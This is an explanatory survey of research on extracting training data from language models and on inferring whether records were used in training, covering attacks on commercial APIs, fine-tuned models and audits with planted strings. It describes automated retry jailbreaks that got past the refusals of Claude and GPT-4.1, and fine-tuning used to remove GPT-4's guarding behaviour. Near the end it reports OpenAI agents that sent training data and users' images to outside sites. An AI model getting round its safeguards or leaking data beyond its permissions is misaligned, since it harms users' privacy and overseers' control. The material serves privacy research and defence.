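Extracting a whole novel might do more harm to a business than extracting a few dozen words from a web page. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They ran the tests through the companies' APIs in August and September 2025. In the main tests, they gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and then repeatedly asked for more. They supplied no other text from the book, so any further match had to come from the model.

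They scored the results by near-verbatim recall. Software lines up the model's output with the book and finds runs of words that appear in both in the same order. It joins runs separated by only a few differing words, then discards any joined run with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of remaining matching words divided by the length of the book.

Suppose a story has 1,000 words. A model reproduces 60 of them exactly, gets one word wrong, and reproduces the next 70. Much later it reproduces another 90. The method joins the first two runs into one of 130 matching words, which is long enough to count, but the run of 90 is too short. The score is therefore 13%, although the model reproduced 220 words exactly. The method is designed to exclude coincidental matches, even though this means missing some real copying.

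The table gives each model's score for each book, as a percentage of the book. A dash means the team did not get past the opening or did not request the rest.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5 | 9.4 | 14.8 | – |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 3.9 |
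| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary gives slightly higher figures for the first Harry Potter book, such as 95.8% for Claude, without explaining the difference.

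Claude produced four books almost whole, two of them in copyright, but 34 of the 45 runs in the table scored below 10%. Even a low score can represent a lot of text when the book is long. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. Claude's score for *Goblet of Fire* would probably have been higher if the team had not stopped the run after 600 requests. By then Claude had produced less than half the book's length, and 73% of those words matched the book.

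The team recovered no text of the thirteenth book, the romance novel *The Duchess War*, from any of the four models. As a check, the team also tested a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and recovered no text from it either.

Gemini and Grok continued the books on request, without an attack on their safeguards. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team used an automated attack that keeps retrying until one request gets through. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. Claude then continued to the end of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter.

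That book cost about $120 to extract from Claude, $8.16 from Grok and $2.44 from Gemini. The Gemini figure covers only the final run. The team spent about $171 in all trying different settings for that book, and someone starting from nothing might have to do the same. A reader can buy the novel for less than it cost to extract from Claude, and Ahmed and colleagues accept that there are easier ways to pirate a book. The low prices matter more to someone who wants to find out what a developer trained on, such as a publisher preparing a lawsuit.

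The scores should not be read as a ranking of the four models, since the team adjusted the settings separately for each one, mostly reported the best single run, and chose most of the books because an open model from Meta was known to have memorized them. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because of its refusals. The researchers recovered more text from it when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. In an informal trial, they also got the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* from OpenAI's ChatGPT website, which they could not reliably do through the API.

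The researchers told all four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app, though the paper does not link this to the findings. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and we cannot infer from the 2025 results how much of a book those would reproduce.

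### When matching text proves memorization

Matching words do not always come from memory. A common phrase may match by chance, and a prompt may contain the words that the researchers then count as recovered. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), a separate critique by a co-author of the book study, raises both problems. It objects to an experiment on fine-tuned models that counted runs of only five words and used prompts that included detailed plot summaries made from the book. A capable model given the right names and events in the right order can easily produce a few of the author's phrases without ever having seen the book.

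The field normally requires 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at about 37 words, along with a negative control. A negative control runs the same test on text the model cannot have seen, to measure how often the test "succeeds" by accident. Cooper helped design the rival way of measuring and so isn't a neutral judge, but the objection is sound.

The book study largely meets this standard. It required matches of at least 100 words, gave models only each book's opening in its main tests, and included a control. The control was a single novel, and no model got past its opening, so the study did not measure how much text a full run on an unseen book would match by chance. With a 100-word minimum, chance matches are unlikely to have changed the results much.

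Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often short matches wrongly suggest memorization. They gave the beginnings of Wikipedia passages to OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages in its training data and for about 1.8% of comparable passages that were not. About a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was therefore good guessing. Liu and colleagues likewise found that some passages outside a model's training data are easy to extract.

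Specially constructed prompts can also make a model appear to have memorized text it never saw in training. Other researchers had proposed searching for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and taking success as a sign of memorization. The method works on a famous saying by hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues found that it works equally well on a remark basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model they tested had finished training.

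Comparison with unseen text can reveal memorization that no attacker could expose by repeated queries. For books in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage could count as memorized even if the model's chance of producing it was as low as 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>, because the chance for similar unseen text was lower still. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractable" only if there is good evidence that the model memorized it and it is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. Measuring such small chances requires access to the model's token probabilities, so a customer who sees only text from an API can confirm memorization only when the model outputs the passage.

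### What makes a model memorize more

Larger models leak more. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of several downloadable models and counted the different 50-token passages that matched their archive:

| Model family | Smaller model: weights | Passages found | Larger model: weights | Passages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 627,719 | 65 billion | 2,934,762 |
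| Falcon | 7 billion | 101,585 | 40 billion | 199,520 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 38,941 | 6.7 billion | 108,787 |

Memorization grew more slowly than model size. The larger LLaMA model has about nine times as many weights as the smaller one but yielded fewer than five times as many passages. Size matters less than how the developer trained the model. The 7-billion-weight models from Mistral and Falcon have similar accuracy, but Mistral's yielded 13 times as many passages. Part of that gap may arise because the archive resembles Mistral's training data more closely, though Nasr and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it.

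Nasr and colleagues also found that the more times a model had trained on the same data, the larger the share of it they could extract. Yet developers have a financial reason to repeat data, because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run for millions of customers. Good text is limited, so longer training usually means going over the same text again. Nasr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, but they could not check.

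Repetition may also explain some of the differences between books. Gemini and Grok each reproduced about 70% of the first Harry Potter book and almost none of the fourth. The first book has probably been copied and quoted online far more often. No outsider has counted the copies in either company's training data, so this explanation is a guess.

Extraction also depends on what the prompt contains. In the standard test, which Google also ran on VaultGemma, many models can continue roughly 1% of their training data when given 50 tokens of the original document. An attacker who doesn't have the document must try other prompts and hope they work. Nasr and colleagues prompted the open model GPT-Neo with random snippets and generated several hundred billion tokens, but recovered only about 35% of a set of training passages that the model could complete from their true openings. The random snippets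 also drew out some passages that the true openings did not.

A longer prompt cannot extract text that the model has not stored. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an attempt to extract the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* using prompts of various lengths, none of which produced anything close to the book's text.

### How well the defences work

Removing duplicates from the training data has done little to reduce extraction from complete models. The makers of Pythia, a family of open models built for research, trained versions with and without duplicate removal. Nasr and colleagues extracted 1.28 million different passages from the ordinary version with 6.9 billion weights, and 1.31 million from the version trained on deduplicated data. Their estimates of the total extractable text were also almost the same. They attribute this to the coarseness of the process,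 since deleting duplicate documents leaves in place a licence notice or quotation that recurs in thousands of otherwise different documents. OpenAI had also removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's dataset.

Training a model to hold conversations and refuse certain requests greatly reduces how much training text it emits. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a similar model without the conversational training, emitted training text about 40 times as often as ChatGPT. In a later test, Nasr and colleagues found that 4.1% of the tokens from the original 70-billion-weight Llama 2 belonged to passages that matched existing text, compared with zero for the chat version of the same model.

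But the training mostly hides the text. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 of the longest passages that ChatGPT had produced under the earlier attack, supplied everything except the last 50 tokens, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, while the Instruct model completed 75%. The earlier attack had shown that all of these passages were still in ChatGPT's weights, so a developer that ran only this standard test on the finished chatbot would have wrongly concluded that it leaked very little. Refusals are also unreliable, since GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one.

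Output filters check what the model has written before the customer receives it. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted material cut short some early tests on Gemini. After changing their settings, Ahmed and colleagues still recovered 74% of the first Harry Potter book. Claude answered 480 consecutive requests for the same book. A filter also needs something to compare the output with. A provider can supply famous novels, but a filter for private records would need a copy or index of those records, which the provider would then have to protect.

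Query limits are more effective against attackers who want any training text they can get than against those who want a particular well-memorized book, which takes far fewer queries. Nasr and colleagues had to generate 500 times as much text to raise the number of passages recovered from GPT-Neo from about 590,000 to 30 million. Grok, however, produced most of the first Harry Potter book in 52 requests. A busy programmer might send more than that in a morning, so no limit that users would tolerate could have prevented it. Price is a better obstacle in this case because each request includes the text produced so far. The Claude run used 29 million input tokens to obtain fewer than 120,000 output tokens.

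A provider could also watch for suspicious patterns, such as the thousands of failed attempts sent to GPT-4.1 for a single opening. The book study did not test whether any of the companies did this.

### What outsiders cannot confirm

In all these experiments, researchers could recognise training text only if they or someone else already had a copy, and further queries cannot remove this limitation. The book study compared its results with copies from Books3, a collection of books that circulated online and was included in several common training datasets. The ChatGPT study relied on an archive of public web text. In one sample of 494 outputs from ChatGPT, the archive contained matches for 70, and a manual Google search raised the total to 150. Outside researchers cannot tell whether the remaining 344 were invented or came from documents that Google does not index.

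The published results therefore concern well-known public text in secret training sets. They prove that commercial models can reproduce long passages of their training data, but they provide little evidence about whether the models would reproduce a contract, a medical record or a chat that occurred once. Feldman's theory gives reasons to expect that models store some rare items, and the passages recovered from GPT-2 show that text can leak even when only one document contains it. But testing today's commercial models on books like *Harry Potter* can't establish whether they leak private records at a meaningful rate.

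It is even harder to check whether a model has reproduced the examples that developers commission to teach it how to behave. These examples are among the most valuable data a company owns, and almost none of them are on the public web. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models can output such examples word for word or nearly so. This could be confirmed only because the developers of those models had published the data. If a commercial model output one of its examples, outsiders could not distinguish it from any other answer.

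Nasr and colleagues looked for personal details in 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs. When an output appeared to contain such details, they were real in about 86% of cases. That rate would be good enough for a fraudster, who needs less proof than a scientist and can test a phone number by dialling it.

Models can also reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it, but how often this happens is unclear. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3. *Probabilistic "Copies"* notes that researchers have rarely studied such accidental copying and understand it poorly.

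The developer has both the model and the data, so it could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving the model the opening of each private record and checking whether it produces the rest. Nasr and colleagues recommend this kind of test. Their ChatGPT results suggest running it on the model before conversational training, because the finished chatbot may pass even though it has memorized the text.

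## Experiments on detecting training records and on fine-tuned models

In the extraction attacks in the last section, a leak could be confirmed only when somebody already had a copy of the text. In membership inference, the attacker starts with a complete record, such as a contract or a patient's discharge summary, and tries to find out whether a developer trained on it. Confirming that the developer did can be harmful in itself. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and Shmatikov, 2016) points out that knowing a patient's record helped train a model for treating a disease can reveal that the patient has the disease.

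### Comparing a model's confidence with a reference

Training a model on a record usually raises the probability the model gives that record. A high probability alone is weak evidence that the record was in the training data, because any good model gives a standard clause a high probability. The attacker also needs a reference, an estimate of the probability the model would give the record if it had not been trained on it. References that are easy to obtain include the probability a different model gives the same text, how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it, and the probabilities of slightly reworded versions.

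An attacker can get a better reference by training models for the purpose. In the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, the attacker trains many models similar to the target, each on a random half of a large pool of records, so any given record is in the training data of about half the models. The attacker then measures how confident each model is about the record. This gives one range of scores for models trained on the record and another for the rest, and the attacker checks which range the target's score fits better. LiRA is among the best-known methods, but few people can afford to train a hundred copies of a large language model.

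### Reading the error rates

An attack gives each record a score, and the attacker flags every record above a chosen cut-off as training data. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records flagged by mistake. Raising the cut-off lowers both. Researchers often summarise performance across all cut-offs with the AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

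An average of this kind can hide serious leaks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's White-Box*, describe an attack on the open Pythia models that needs the model's weights. On the version with a billion weights it had a true positive rate of 22% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Suppose someone runs it on 2,000 people, half of whom have a record in the training data:

| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
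|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accused | 220 | 5 |
| Not accused | 780 | 995 |

Of the 225 people the attack identifies as being in the training data, 220 are, so it exposes those 220 people with 98% certainty. Its overall accuracy is only 61% (1,215 of 2,000 people). A different attack could have the same accuracy by doing slightly better than chance on everyone, without exposing anyone with confidence.

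The attack's reliability also depends on what share of the people tested were in the training data. If the same 1,000 people were on a list of 100,000, the attack would wrongly flag 495 others, and only 31% of the people it flagged would have been in the training data. An attacker who already suspects that a particular person's record was used is therefore more dangerous than one who tests everyone in a directory.

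### The first test on commercial services

In 2016 Google and Amazon let customers upload a table of data and pay to have a model trained on it. Customers could query the model through an API, but neither company revealed what kind of model it had built. Shokri and colleagues used these services to train models, each on 10,000 shopping records. The models sorted shoppers into types and returned a probability for every type.

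To attack the target models, the researchers trained "shadow models" on similar records of their own, using the same services. They knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, so they could train another model to distinguish its answers on those records from its answers on others. They then applied this model to the target models' answers. Its median accuracy was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

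The attack did not require real shopping data. The researchers could start with a random record, change a few entries, keep the changes that raised the target model's confidence, and repeat until they had a plausible shopping record. With shadow models trained on these synthetic records, the attack was still 90% accurate against Google's model.

The 2017 version of *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* adds an attack on Texas hospital discharge records, with an accuracy of over 70%. It also examines overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples much better than the general pattern, as a cause of the leaks. Google's shopping model showed signs of overfitting, since it classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.6% of new ones. When a model did equally well on both, as one trained on census data did, the attack was no better than guessing.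 Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Amazon's model had an even wider accuracy gap between training and new records and leaked less.

### Why large language models looked safe in 2024

Large language models overfit much less because developers train them on far more data and usually go over it about once. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Pythia's training data came from the Pile, a public collection with a held-back portion, so the researchers could compare seen and unseen text of the same kind. For most kinds of text, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6, though the AUC for computer code was as high as 0.72. On a mixture of all the text, the best attack on the largest model scored 0.558.

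Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. First, a single pass over a huge dataset leaves only a faint trace of any one record, and the attacks worked better on models that had made several passes. Second, unseen text overlaps so heavily with seen text that it isn't obvious what "unseen" means. In an average unseen Wikipedia passage, about a third of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data, and in code the figure was 77%.

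They also found that when they changed a few tokens in a training record, the attacks confidently classified it as unseen, often with more confidence than they did text that really was unseen. An auditor who uses these attacks to check a model for leaks may therefore test a slightly different version of a medical note and find no leak, even though the model has learned everything in the note.

### Test sets that gave the answer away

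Some earlier papers had reported much better results, with AUCs of 0.8 or more. These papers usually had no held-back portion of the training data to test on, so they used a substitute assembled afterwards. WikiMIA, a popular test set, used Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as the seen text and pages about events after the start of 2023 as the unseen text. An attack could score well on it just by telling old pages from new ones.

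*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) exposed the problem by using "attacks" that never query a model. On WikiMIA, a program that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3% of the seen pages at a false positive rate of 5%, and one that looked at which words occurred identified 94.7%. The best published attack, which used the model, identified 43.2%. The blind attacks beat the published results on all eight test sets tried, including one where the seen and unseen papers were only a month apart. Even a month matters because papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain terms such as "GPT-4".

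These results show that the tests could not establish whether the published attacks worked, not that the attacks fail. *SoK* (2024), a review from Imperial College London, found the same kind of flaw in every test set of this sort that it analysed. Even after this criticism, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses a newer version of WikiMIA, and acknowledges that this version probably has the same flaw because its makers only changed the dates.

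The novelist from the first section could make this mistake. If she showed that a model predicted text from her old novels more confidently than text from her latest one, a developer could reply that the model predicts older prose more confidently in general. She would need a fairer comparison, such as one between published chapters and unpublished chapters written at the same time.

With enough text, she might succeed even though the signal from each paragraph is weak. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference does work on large language models when the tester combines evidence from many documents. A test that classifies 52% of paragraphs correctly would be useless for one paragraph, but over 10,000 it would give about 5,200 correct answers where guessing would give about 5,000. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference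 of even 100. Because paragraphs from the same author are not statistically independent, real collections need a larger margin.

*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test for data owners who can see only a model's text output. The owner trains the model further through the provider's fine-tuning service, then compares how much the model's answers change on the suspect dataset and on similar data that the developer could not have had. A provider can hinder the test by randomising the model's answers or limiting how long customers may train. OpenAI has decided to close its fine-tuning service, which will make the test impossible there.

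### What stronger attacks found

The poor results of 2024 might have been due to weak attacks, since nobody had run LiRA on language models at a realistic scale. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) did so by training more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to a billion weights, on web text. Each attack used 128 reference models.

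LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. After one pass over the usual amount of data for a model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and larger models were not consistently easier to attack. Training on the same data repeatedly made more difference. For a model with 44 million weights, one pass over the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while two passes over half of it gave 0.744. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

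LiRA's predictions about individual records were also unreliable. Of the 1,000 records it rated most likely to be training data, only 713 were, so a high rating would be weak evidence in a lawsuit. For many records, the prediction could change when the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order. Longer records and those that came late in training were easier to detect.

None of the 713 records could be extracted in practice. Even for the most exposed record, an attacker given the first 50 tokens would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. This fits the proof that detection and extraction are separate risks.

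Hayes and colleagues regard their results as a ceiling on what attacks that need less computation could achieve. That is reasonable for attacks that rely on the probability the model assigns to a record, but someone with the weights has more information. Wang and colleagues used the weights to calculate how strongly further training on a record would change each layer of the model, which tends to differ between training records and other records. They trained a classifier on these measurements for 10,000 known training records and 10,000 others. This classifier produced the 22% figure in the worked example. At the same false positive rate, a simple attack using only the model's probabilities caught 0.25%, which is worse than guessing. A more sophisticated attack, which used token probabilities from an API to reconstruct the model's final layer, caught about 1.2%.

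So keeping the weights behind an API makes a developer's training records substantially harder to detect. The same result suggests a way to audit developers without making them publish their data. *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, a summary by SAFR AI Lab, the Harvard group behind the attack, proposes that a company could give an auditor the weights and as few as 1,000 training records. The auditor could then build a test for whether any other record was in the training data.

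### Telling real extractions from invented ones

Anyone who extracts text from a model has to work out which of it is really training data, and membership inference is the obvious tool. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested how much it helps. They took 1,000 passages that each occurred once in the Pile, gave the open model GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each, and generated 20 continuations per passage. Choosing the continuation with the highest probability under the model gave the right one for 50.8% of the passages, and the best of ten more elaborate methods did so for 51.0%. The passages came from a benchmark designed to be fairly easy, so the success rate on ordinary training text would be lower.

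Membership inference was more useful for judging whether the chosen continuation was correct. The model's probability alone separated correct continuations from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.826, and the best method raised this to 0.879. With that method, at a 5% false positive rate, an attacker could confirm about 41% of the genuine extractions. These figures are far better than the ones Duan and colleagues obtained. Membership inference works best on records that have already leaked, probably because a model that can reproduce 50 tokens exactly has memorized them unusually well.

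### Models fine-tuned on a small private dataset

Fine-tuning removes most of the obstacles that attackers face with pre-trained models. The dataset is small, and the model trains on it repeatedly. The attacker can also use the original model as an almost ideal reference for comparison, since only the fine-tuned model was trained on the private data.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia and Llama models on 1,000 records, equivalent to about 660 pages of text. Their attack divides the fine-tuned model's error on a record by the base model's error on it. After a single training pass, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99, and SAFR AI Lab reports a true positive rate of around 95% at a false positive rate of 1%. The attack needs both models' probabilities for the record, but not their weights.

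They then tried to extract the records by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each one, generating 20 continuations, and picking the one whose probability had risen most compared with the base model. The table shows the percentage of these picks that exactly matched the record's next 50 tokens.

| Model | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 0.0 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 79.8 |
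| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.0 | 1.6 | 47.2 | 87.4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.8 | 7.8 | 59.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 0.6 | 9.8 | 60.2 | 90.2 |
| Llama chat version, 7 billion | 0.4 | 14.4 | 62.2 | 89.2 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as recovering over half of the fine-tuning dataset after three passes. This slightly overstates the result, because one model fell short of half and the test recovered 50 tokens from records that averaged about 440. An attacker could feed each recovered piece back in to get the next, but the experiment did not measure how much more text this would recover.

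The attacker also needs to know how the record begins, but not necessarily much of it. After two passes, when Wang and colleagues supplied only two tokens, the chat version of Llama had more than a one in ten chance of producing the next 50 tokens for 13.6% of the records. They give the example of a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient files with the patient's name at the top, where someone who knew only the name might be able to get the file.

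Withholding token probabilities makes it harder for an attacker to tell which outputs are real training text, but it cannot stop the model from producing that text. Al Sahili and colleagues tested an attacker who sees only the model's text output. They fine-tuned two small open models for three passes on 14,500 ordinary Enron emails and 2,000 emails containing a phone number. They used LoRA, a common method that takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then gave each model the text preceding a phone number and recorded its most likely continuation. The table shows the percentage of phone numbers recovered by the number of copies of the email in the training data.

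| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 33.5 | 37.6 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 44.8 | 60.8 | 87.6 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

The Enron emails have been public for years, so the base models may already have memorized some of these phone numbers. People also put the same number at the bottom of every message, so some numbers may have occurred more often than the table indicates. Still, both models output more than twice as large a share of the numbers at five copies as at one, which is hard to explain except by memorization during fine-tuning. An attacker who could also see token probabilities could tell fairly well which numbers were correct, since the models' confidence separated correct from incorrect numbers with an AUC of about 0.91.

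Many firms fine-tune on pairs of instructions and model answers, which are expensive to write and which a competitor could reuse. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows part of the instruction or part of the answer, perhaps a quarter of the instruction, and wants the other half of the pair. Asking the model directly often fails because one wrong token early in the answer makes the rest diverge from the training text. The paper's method finds points where the answer could have continued differently, generates the alternatives, and keeps the one that most distinguishes the fine-tuned model from a base model. It reconstructed text about 10% better on average than direct questioning. The attack needs token probabilities. Of the 14 API providers that Li and colleagues checked, 13 supplied them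 or planned to, but OpenAI no longer does so for GPT-5, and Anthropic does not for Claude.

### What a hosted fine-tuned model reveals

Most of these experiments used small open models that the researchers fine-tuned on their own computers. There is much less evidence about models that firms fine-tune on a commercial provider's service, where the provider may add filters and choose some training settings. Fine-tuning works the same way in both cases, so a firm has no reason to assume its hosted model is safer until it has tested that model.

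A model's output can reveal what its fine-tuning data is about even when no record leaks. In November 2026, *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* reported an attempt to identify the subject area of a model's fine-tuning data from the text it writes. The attempt succeeded for 23 of 36 models (64%), and adding token probabilities did not improve the accuracy. With so few models, the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 86%. The law firm would lose nothing if the subject were identified, because it already advertises its assistant as a legal one, but a drug company might not want competitors to know which disease its internal documents are about.

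A fine-tuning service can also let customers extract the provider's own training data. Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-4 by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train away some of the conversational behaviour that normally keeps the model from outputting such text.

### Audits with planted strings

A firm can measure its own exposure before launch by planting canaries, made-up strings that occur nowhere else, in its training data. *SoK* recommends randomly inserted unique sequences as one way to avoid the flaws of earlier test sets. If the firm chooses at random which strings to plant, the planted and unplanted strings do not differ in age, style or subject, so any difference in how the model responds to them must come from training.

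The law firm could write 2,000 fake clauses, each with a random 12-digit reference number, and choose 1,000 of them at random. It would insert these into the contracts used to fine-tune a trial model and keep the other 1,000 for comparison. It could plant some clauses once and others five times, as Al Sahili and colleagues did with their emails, to see how much repetition matters. Afterwards, it would leave all the fake clauses out of the training data for the model it intends to launch.

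To test for extraction, the firm gives the trial model the opening of each planted clause and checks whether it completes the number. The model could not plausibly guess 12 random digits, so each success is a leak. If it completes none of the 1,000 numbers, the firm can be about 95% confident that the extraction rate for strings of this kind, under this attack, is below 0.3%.

The detection test scores all 2,000 clauses and sets the cut-off so that only five of the 1,000 unplanted ones exceed it, a false positive rate of 0.5%. Suppose 220 of the 1,000 planted clauses also exceed it. This result can expose a false claim of differential privacy. Leaving aside delta, differential privacy limits the true positive rate to e<sup>ε</sup> times the false positive rate. At an epsilon of 2, the limit would be 3.7%, or 37 planted clauses. Catching 220 implies an epsilon of at least ln(0.22/0.005), or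 about 3.8, so it would be strong evidence against a provider's claim of an epsilon of 2, even allowing for chance.

A test that finds little leakage is less conclusive, because a better attack might find more. Calculations by Swanberg and colleagues also suggested that canaries made of random digits can understate the danger to more guessable details, such as names. A firm using a hosted service usually can't run attacks that need the model's weights, and would have to ask the provider to run them.

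If the audit finds that the model leaks training records, the simplest remedy is to train for fewer passes. Wang and colleagues could extract around half of the records after three passes, but less than 1% after one. Even after one pass, though, they could still detect that nearly all of the records had been used in training. A firm that needs to hide whose documents it used would have to fine-tune with differential privacy or deny access to anyone who might want to find out.

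## Leaks and copying seen in working services

An audit with planted strings tests what a model can output. It cannot detect a leak from the computers where the provider stores the data, and the clearest recent leak of training data came from such computers.

### The images from ChatGPT users

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that use software and work through many steps by themselves) in its research environment had sent training data and evaluation data (material for testing models) to outside services. It did so in an update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, where it tracks its review of misbehaviour by its agents. According to a news summary, *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the vast majority of the data did not come from users. But in 53 cases, the agents posted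 images that people had given to ChatGPT on image-hosting sites.

The sites did not list the links publicly, so strangers were less likely to find the images, but an unlisted link generally works for anyone who has it. OpenAI said in a statement, "This is not an appropriate use of this data" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*).

*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the agents apparently got the images from OpenAI's own store of training data. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) reports that the images came from people who had not opted out of training. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business and API accounts unless an administrator opts in, so by default the store held no business files for the agents to post.

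That default does not cover every way an agent could leak business data. Conrad Stosz, of the research group Transluce, told Mills that an agent working for a company could plausibly reveal sensitive information the company had let it see. Such a leak would happen while the agent was working, whether or not anyone had trained a model on the information.

OpenAI tries to anonymise users' data before training by removing account details, then running software called Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. In *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, OpenAI claims the filter detects far more than standard tools. But some identifying details might survive, according to people familiar with the company's practices cited in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). Photographs are especially difficult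 to anonymise, since a face or a house front can identify someone without any text. Anonymisation also has a drawback after a leak. OpenAI says it cannot link the 53 cases to user accounts, so it presumably cannot warn the people affected.

By 28 September, hosting companies had taken down most of the images and OpenAI was still trying to get the rest removed. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted them, or whether they showed real people or were AI-generated. Most reporters took the figure of 53 to mean images, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) points out that it could mean 53 users with several images each. The count may rise, because OpenAI is working backwards through its agents' logs month by month and expects the review to take months.

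Less is known about data that did not come from users. The news coverage does not establish whether the agents sent out any documents OpenAI had licensed or examples it had paid professionals to write.

None of the defences in the last three sections would have helped. Even if OpenAI had trained with a very strict privacy budget, so that its models revealed almost nothing about any single image, the agents could still have posted the original file. A leaked file is also worse than an extracted passage in that it is complete and nobody has to work out whether the model invented it. Training software has to read the data, so a developer can't lock the data away during training, but the developer can restrict what else on the network can read it and what can leave the network. OpenAI says it has since secured its systems against data leaving them and added monitoring.

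Other services have exposed prompts and conversations without a model reproducing them in its output. The image generator GenNomis left its data unsecured (Tom's Guide, *AI image generator's data leak exposed thousands of prompts*). In August 2025 OpenAI removed a feature that had let Google index ChatGPT conversations (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). In March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The Brussels Times was therefore wrong to call OpenAI's image leak the company's first known security incident to affect user data. Mills more carefully calls it the first publicly known case of the company's *agents* mishandling such data.

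### Claims that a model repeated a company's secrets

Many businesses worry that an employee will paste a confidential document into a chatbot, the provider will train on the conversation, and a later model will repeat the document to a competitor. There is no publicly confirmed case of this happening to a business.

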